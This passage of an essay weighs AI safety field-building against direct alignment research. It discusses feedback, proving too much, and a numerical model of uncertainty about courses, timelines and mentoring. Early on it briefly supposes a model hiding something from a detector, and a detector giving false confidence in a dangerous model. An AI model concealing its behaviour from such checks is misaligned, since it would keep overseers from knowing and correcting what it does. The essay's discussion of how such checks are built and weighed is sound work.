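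The engineer's detector could have either effect. Her company might conclude from a good score that a model is safe to release. If the detector catches a model hiding something, she will have made a hidden problem visible, which Dai considers almost as good as solving it. Making leaders understand a problem largely depends on communication, so Dai's argument partly supports outreach.

### Is persuasion a sign of being right?

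People who do outreach can measure agreement much more easily than truth. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and won the support of 112 for its campaign on superintelligence, extinction risk and binding regulation. Alfour cites these numbers and says that people who had warned of "downside risks" and recommended a focus on current issues were wrong.

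The numbers are good evidence that lawmakers would support such a campaign. They don't reduce the worry about downsides, because a campaign that later led to a bad law or a backlash could also have begun with 112 supporters.

The same mistake can go unnoticed in a course. If nine in ten students finish more worried about AI, the organiser may conclude that the students have learned something, but a persuasive course built on a false argument could get the same result. She could also give students an argument with a deliberate error in it and ask them what is wrong. If some applicants, chosen at random, take the same test before starting the course, she can compare their answers with those of students who have finished it. If the students who finished are more worried but no better at finding the error, they have accepted the course's conclusion without learning how to judge it.

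Researchers mistake agreement for truth too. If senior researchers decide what counts as good work, and newcomers become senior by doing that kind of work, a poor standard can last a long time. But a researcher who doubts a result can publish a failed replication, which others then have to deal with, while a student who doubts a course usually leaves. Public campaigns are an exception within outreach, because AI companies and other opponents have the knowledge and the motive to attack a campaigner's claims.

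### Who pays for a mistake?

*Now what*, the essay on field-building, traces some of these failures to organisers who don't feel the effects of their own mistakes. Its author had met people who took one AI safety course after another, expecting to become researchers, and then found no next step. The experience put some of them off the field. They had lost their time, but the organisers could still report their course completions.

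The essay advises anyone who wants to build the field to spend about six months on research first. Someone who has had a research project fail, or has spent a year on an idea nobody else understood, can prepare students for the problems they are likely to face. This seems sensible, and would probably make an organiser better at judging which research to recommend. The evidence is thin, though. The essay praises two groups whose founders had research experience, but its author works on similar subjects and admits to being biased in their favour.

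Researchers also learn from experience about only some kinds of failure. If the engineer's detector misses an obvious case, she may have to withdraw a paper, and she will remember it. But if it gives her company false confidence in a dangerous model, most of the harm will fall on other people, possibly years after she has changed jobs. Like organisers, researchers don't personally suffer the consequences of their most serious mistakes.

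An organiser can learn about her mistakes by asking the people who suffered from them. She can write to former students a year later and find out who is stuck. If she and other organisers teach a thousand people in total, they can tell a random half of the groups how few research jobs there are, and see within months whether those students make better plans. A researcher can't question a future AI system to find out whether today's tests were useful.

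Surveys won't replace a critic who wants to find fault, since the organiser still chooses the questions. But she could hire a sceptical researcher to sit in on some classes, interview the students who dropped out and publish a report she couldn't edit. That might cost about $850, which is what ODYSSEY spent on reviewing a single paper.

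## Does the objection prove too much?

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also support a conclusion that its own supporters reject. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God is the greatest being anyone can conceive, that existing is greater than not existing, and that God must therefore exist. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same steps would show that a perfect island exists. He could make this objection without finding the faulty step. Scott Alexander (2013) admits in *Proving Too Much* that the name is confusing, because making such an argument is a fallacy, while pointing it out is a sound reply.

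The parity reply is the same sort of complaint, that the objection would count against alignment research as well as courses. Mizrahi warns in *On Proving Too Much* that such a complaint can mean that a premise is false, that the premises are inconclusive, or that the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The parity reply disputes the numbered objection's premise that research has better feedback. An objector can answer by stating more carefully which rule about feedback lies behind the objection, and there are at least four possible rules.

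| Name | Rule | Does the parity reply defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth rule | Avoid any work that can't get ground truth | Yes, as a reason to prefer research |
| Comparison rule | Prefer whichever work has better feedback | No, but research won't always win |
| Learning rule | Prefer the work that teaches its workers more | No |
| Scrutiny rule | Check a plan harder for each extra step between it and its effect | No |

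### Avoiding all work without ground truth

Under the ground-truth rule, the engineer should turn down the course, the laboratory and the policy institute, so nobody who thinks alignment research is worth doing can accept the rule.

Someone else may accept the rule and everything that follows from it. *One Man's Modus Ponens* collects cases in which two people agree that an argument is valid but draw opposite conclusions. If the reasons for not eating dogs apply equally to pigs, one person may give up pork and another may decide that eating dogs is fine. Similarly, a donor who hears that alignment research is as unmeasurable as movement building may stop funding both and pay for bed nets instead, and the parity reply gives that donor no reason to resume funding either.

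Kaufman came close to this position in his 2015 talk *Why Global Poverty?* He said that theorists working on AI risk might prove the theorems they set out to prove and win the respect of mathematicians, but still have no way to discover that they had chosen the wrong mathematics. For direct work, he recommended global poverty, where the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated very roughly that saving a life with bed nets cost $2,300.

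But Kaufman thought the feedback from movement building was somewhat limited but good enough for people to make progress, and he tried to divide his own efforts equally between growing the movement and helping people directly. So he ranked movement building above AI safety research on feedback, which is the reverse of the ranking in the feedback-loop objection. His ranking made sense for a movement whose recruits could give to bed-net charities. A course in AI safety mostly leads to AI safety research, so anyone who gives up the research because nobody can measure its effect should give up the course as well.

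In *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"* (2022), Kaufman called part of his argument "mostly wrong". He had overlooked the value of finding out which work would reduce existential risk, which could turn up options better than the best ones in global poverty. The ground-truth rule would have ruled out that exploration, because nobody has ground truth at the start. He also explained that he had mainly been criticising MIRI's approach. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out about a year after his talk and had an enormous influence on the field, and he liked that one of its authors emphasised grounding the work in experiments. By 2022, he still had doubts about much AI safety work, but he thought that someone looking for direct work would probably do more good on existential risk than on global poverty, depending on personal fit.

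A donor who follows the ground-truth rule can miss chances to do a lot of good. By GiveWell's 2015 estimate, a million dollars spent on bed nets would save about 435 lives. A million dollars spent on AI safety would do as much good, counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 18 million. No study could detect a change that small, or one a thousand times larger, so the donor would have to refuse to fund the AI safety work even if it would do a thousand times as much good as the bed nets.

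Donors do have a reason to want such a rule, because anyone can claim a tiny effect on an enormous catastrophe. Mizrahi's examples include Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is eternal. Critics reply that the same reasoning supports belief in any rival god who promises as much. A donor who funds every project with a story about extinction has a similar problem. But the ground-truth rule is a crude way to avoid it, because it also excludes well-argued projects.

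### Choosing the work with better feedback

The comparison rule is harder to object to. Even if neither job will ever give the engineer ground truth, one may give her faster or more valid proxies, and it seems reasonable to prefer that job.

The objector then has to accept whichever work the comparison favors. The organizers of a large course that admits applicants at random may learn more about its effects in two years than a theorist learns about a threat model in ten. Applied strictly, the comparison rule would move people out of much conceptual research before moving them out of such a course. It would also rank bed nets above everything in AI safety. An objector who lets feedback override all other considerations is therefore led to the same conclusion as under the ground-truth rule.

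Most objectors probably want feedback to be one consideration among several, so it matters how much difference feedback makes. Suppose the course would do four times as much good as the engineer's research if she never improved either. If good feedback lets her make the research 50% more valuable while the course stays the same, the course is still ahead by 4 to 1.5. The objector could deny that the course would start four times ahead, but that is a disagreement about the size of the benefit, which better feedback on research doesn't settle.

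### Choosing the work that teaches more

The learning rule comes from the 2016 comment in which a reader of Shah's post suggested that a community learns more from direct work. Better feedback was only one of the reader's reasons. Direct work might also build wider networks, and knowing one field deeply might be the best way to understand the world, much as some colleges require students to specialise even though they mainly want to teach critical thinking. The reader asked whether it would be better for the effective altruism community, ten years later, to consist mostly of people with a decade's experience of movement building or of people such as biologists, computer scientists and lawyers.

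The parity reply does not address this, because people can learn a lot from work that does no good. For example, in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Neel Nanda describes spending a year after university on three AI safety internships. He calls the first "kind of useless impact wise" and says his work during the second, at DeepMind, was not particularly impactful either. But the second taught him real skills and convinced him that AI safety was a career he could have.

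Organisers learn from their work too. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, says his university's effective altruism group gave him experience in managing projects and building a field. That experience is more useful for running a programme than for judging research, so the objector may still be right that researchers learn the scarcer skill.

Even so, the learning rule doesn't clearly favour research for the community as a whole. The 2016 reader left open whether a community learns faster by teaching its existing members or by recruiting people who already have knowledge. If the engineer's course leads four people to do research, all four get the experience she gave up. She would also probably learn more from her first year of research than from her tenth. So the learning rule is a better reason to do research early in a career than to avoid movement building permanently.

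### Checking long plans harder

Hurford proposed the scrutiny rule in 2015 and Shah endorsed it. The rule can apply to research as well as movement building, since both can have many steps. The engineer's detector can prevent a catastrophe only if it works on models that are really dangerous, her company uses it, and someone acts on the alarm.

A course adds several steps before these. Her students have to learn enough to do useful research, and some who otherwise wouldn't have done such research have to take it up. Every step in the research then has to succeed for them, as it would for her. The course therefore deserves more checking than the research it leads to, and the parity reply doesn't change that. But a course can pass the check, so the scrutiny rule doesn't by itself support the objection's conclusion.

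Shah also noted that when an organisation supports many others, at least one of them is very likely to have some effect. The same applies to students. If each of twenty graduates independently has a 10% chance of doing useful research, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will. But if they have all learned the same mistaken approach, they may all fail. An outsider checking the course should therefore look hardest at what the graduates have in common, including the kind of research they learned to do.

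The check should also include burdens on other people. In 2021, Shah wrote that people trying to improve the supply of AI safety researchers often asked for an hour or two of Shah's time, and Shah doubted that anyone's cost-effectiveness estimate included these hours.

### How much doubt does a course inherit?

A simple model separates the doubts about a course from the doubts about research. Suppose N people go into alignment research after a programme. A share c of them would not have done so without it, and the research of one person is worth r. The programme is then worth

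N × c × r.

The organisers can count N, but they are unsure of c and much less sure of r. For illustration, measure the uncertainty in powers of ten. Let c have a standard deviation of 0.3, which means that about two times in three the true value is within a factor of two of the best guess. Let r have a standard deviation of 1.0, which means a factor of ten. If the errors in c and r are unrelated, the uncertainty in the total is

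√(0.3² + 1.0²) = √1.09 ≈ 1.04,

or a factor of about 11.

Uncertainty about the value of research accounts for 92% of the variance. If the organisers ran a perfect trial and learned c exactly, they would reduce the overall uncertainty only from a factor of 11 to a factor of 10. So the objection that nobody knows whether AI safety courses reduce the risk is mostly an objection about the value of research.

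The figure of 0.3 understates the uncertainty about c for today's programmes. For example, BlueDot's count of alumni in the field is consistent with any c from 1% to 30%. If that range covers the true value two times in three, the standard deviation of c is about 0.74, and research accounts for only 65% of the variance. Organisers who have never studied c therefore can't attribute nearly all of their uncertainty to research. With either figure, the value of the course is more uncertain than the value of the research it leads to, so an objector whose only concern is uncertainty can still prefer research.

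### When the value of research cancels out

How much the inherited doubt matters depends on what the engineer would do instead. If she is deciding between the course and bed nets, all the uncertainty in r remains. If she would otherwise do the research herself, she is comparing N × c × r with r. Provided that her recruits do similar work about as well as she would, and that the work does some good, r cancels and the course is better when

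N × c > 1.

Even without knowing how much her detector reduces the risk of catastrophe, she can see that four people doing such work would achieve more than one person would.

If four of her twenty students go into research each year for ten years, N is 40. If c is 10%, she has added four researchers and the field has lost one, herself, assuming that their careers are as long as the one she gives up. The estimate of c could be off by a factor of two, so the true number added is probably between two and eight. Organisers could estimate N and c from a large joint trial within about two years, but nobody may ever learn r.

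The cancellation is exact only if the value of her research and the value of her recruits' work rise and fall together. Let ρ be the correlation between the two values on the same scale, with ρ = 1 for identical work and ρ = 0 for unrelated work. If each value is uncertain by 1.0, the uncertainty in the comparison is √(0.3² + 2(1 − ρ)).

| Correlation (ρ) | Uncertainty in the comparison | Chance that the course does more good |
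|---|---|---|
| 1 | A factor of 2 | 98% |
| 0.9 | A factor of 3.5 | 87% |
| 0.5 | A factor of 11 | 72% |
| 0 | A factor of 28 | 66% |

The last column assumes that the errors are normally distributed on this scale and that the best guess for one recruit's research is the same as for her own. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the comparison is much less certain. If she would have built detectors and most of her graduates go into agent foundations or policy, she again has to judge which kind of work is more valuable, which no trial of her course can measure.

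*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses a similar shortcut. Its estimates, from models built for the Center for AI Safety, cover a fellowship, an undergraduate course, a university group and research stipends. They measure benefits in "quality-adjusted research years", so a reader can compare two programmes without knowing how much a year of research reduces the risk. The unit doesn't help a donor choose between a student group and bed nets. The estimates also count only technical safety research, which matters for a programme with broader aims, like the Atlas Fellowship.

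### When the cancellation fails

The engineer's recruits may be weaker researchers than she is. If each recruit's work is worth a quarter of hers, she needs four of them just to make up for her absence. She may need far more if most of the progress in AI safety comes from a few exceptional people and she is one of them. She can get some evidence by asking experienced researchers to compare samples of her graduates' work with her own, preferably with the names removed. But they would be judging quality, which is only a proxy for r.

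Research can also do harm, and then r is negative. Dividing both sides of an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so N × c above 1 now means the course is worse. Four recruits would do four times the damage. If the engineer discovered the problem, she could stop her own work that day, but she couldn't make her graduates stop theirs. The parity reply doesn't answer this version of the original objection, which depends on how easily she can undo a mistake, regardless of which job lets her discover it sooner.

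In an appendix to her post, Bergal says that programmes can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas to a wide audience, putting off people who would have been sympathetic, or giving power to people who make the field worse. She counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a substantial harm from past work by groups concerned with catastrophic risk. Her best guess is still that this work has been very positive overall, but she doesn't give her detailed reasons.

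A shortage of mentors causes a different problem. If each of the forty graduates needs 100 hours of an experienced researcher's time, they use 4,000 hours in total, or about two years of full-time work, though only four of them are additional researchers. That may be worthwhile if the mentors have the hours to spare. But if the mentors can take ten newcomers a year and already have ten, another course only changes who gets the places. In that case, the engineer would do more good by becoming a mentor herself.

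AI may make mentors harder to find. A commenter on Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of the people who start studying or working on AI safety in the next year will always be worse at research than AI systems, and expected mentors to gain little from working with them. Someone replied that most of the benefit of AI safety work comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI, and very little from research. If that is right, r is the wrong quantity for an organiser to multiply, and the engineer's own research is a poor standard of comparison.

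### Training people who can change direction

Uncertainty about research is sometimes an argument for movement building. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord imagined someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might then find that another risk was more important, that policy work would have been more useful, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Ord called this nearsightedness. It reduces the value of early research on a specific problem more than the value of money, influence or willing people, because these can be redirected to wherever they turn out to be needed.

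Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that an hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work. But he added that some problems take many stages to solve, so people have to start early. He also said that early research can show whether a risk is real and attract the attention of other academics, and that a movement whose work stays abstract for too long will struggle to survive. He warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

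In the 2016 discussion of Shah's post, one reader made a similar argument about causes. The reader wrote that people who are sure which cause is best should work on it, but those who are unsure may do better to build up resources they can use for any cause.

Hurford had warned that this could become an excuse. Too many people, Hurford included, gave to movement building because it felt like supporting everything at once, and so avoided the hard work of deciding which causes were best. Hurford made an exception for donors who were funding research into that question or hoped to attract people who could help answer it. Another reader of Shah's post made a comparison with companies, which shouldn't hire lots of people before working out their business model.

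Someone who runs an AI safety course has already chosen a cause. She may put off choosing between kinds of research, but not for long, because she has to pick readings, invite speakers and tell graduates where to apply. If she doesn't think about which research is best, her students will probably follow whatever is fashionable or hiring. She could test herself by writing down what she would tell a strong graduate to work on now, and what evidence would change her advice. If she can't, Hurford's warning applies to her.

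The flexibility argument also depends on feedback. Being able to change direction is only useful if someone finds out which direction is better, and some of that knowledge has to come from research. So a defender of movement building can't say that research never gets useful feedback and also promise that graduates will move to whatever research proves most useful. The defender can reply that partial evidence is enough. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after a simple probe beat them, even though nobody had learned anything about the probability of a catastrophe. But that evidence came from research, so a community that trained flexible people and put off all research would leave them with little evidence for choosing a direction.

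Researchers can change direction too. If the engineer would abandon her detector as readily as her graduates would abandon theirs, flexibility cancels out of the comparison, just as r does. That leaves Ord's point that most of her recruits' work would happen later than hers, when people may know more about which problems matter.

That advantage shrinks when less time is left. In the example above, a year of teaching adds 0.4 researchers. Suppose new researchers need two years before they do useful work, and that safety research stops mattering T years from now, when AI transforms the world. A year of teaching then produces 0.4 × (T − 2) years of research, compared with the one year she gave up. Teaching is worth more only if T is above 4.5.

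Ord used a survey that put a 50% chance on roughly human-level AI by 2040. By March 2026, his own median for AI that could transform the world was 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he gave it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. On those figures, the engineer's teaching would probably produce results in time. On Daniel Kokotajlo's, it would probably come too late. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at almost every cognitive task.

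Ord accepts that movement building, training and new research fields produce results only after some years, and that shorter projects mostly do better over the next three years. He wants people collectively to prepare for AI arriving either early or late. When Wiblin interviewed him in July 2026, he still thought human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away. The engineer can shorten the delay before her students contribute by teaching people who already have most of the skills. If they could contribute within six months, the break-even point would fall from 4.5 years to three.

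### Each kind of work needs the other

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Bergal that capacity-building is underrated and that people should do more of it. He also called object-level work "complementary to capacity building" and said that people doing object-level work should spend a larger fraction of their time helping with capacity-building. Activities are complementary when doing more of one makes the other more valuable. In this case, researchers produce work that newcomers can study and can teach them directly, while newcomers help researchers pursue more ideas than they could alone.

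Bergal's post gives an example of this. A student joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety club and met Shlegeris at one of the club's retreats. The student applied to MATS, did the fellowship at Redwood and has worked there since. It would be hard to divide the credit between the club, the fellowship and the research organisation, since he might not have got there without all three. Shlegeris says MATS and Redwood have different philosophies of how to get more safety research done, and finds it very unclear which is better.

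If the two kinds of work are complements, the engineer may do best with a mixture. Suppose she spends a share t of her time on teaching. Her research is worth 1 − t. Her teaching is worth 4t(1 − t), because she teaches better the more research she does. The total is

(1 − t)(1 + 4t),

which is highest when t is 3/8. She then achieves about 1.56 times as much as she would by doing research alone. The formula is too harsh on full-time organisers, since it gives no value to someone who teaches and does no research, while many good programmes depend on such people. But it shows why asking whether research is better than movement building may have no general answer. The next hour is worth more in teaching while t is below 3/8 and more in research above it.

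The same is true of a whole field, except that different people can supply the two parts. The next person should recruit if experienced researchers can't fill their free places, and learn to supervise if good applicants can't find supervisors. Greenblatt's view doesn't settle which shortage is worse, since Bergal included it in a section called "Social proof" and it isn't an independent survey of opinion. Programmes could provide better evidence by publishing how many qualified applicants they reject for lack of a mentor and how many mentors they can't match with a suitable applicant. They could collect both numbers in one admissions round.
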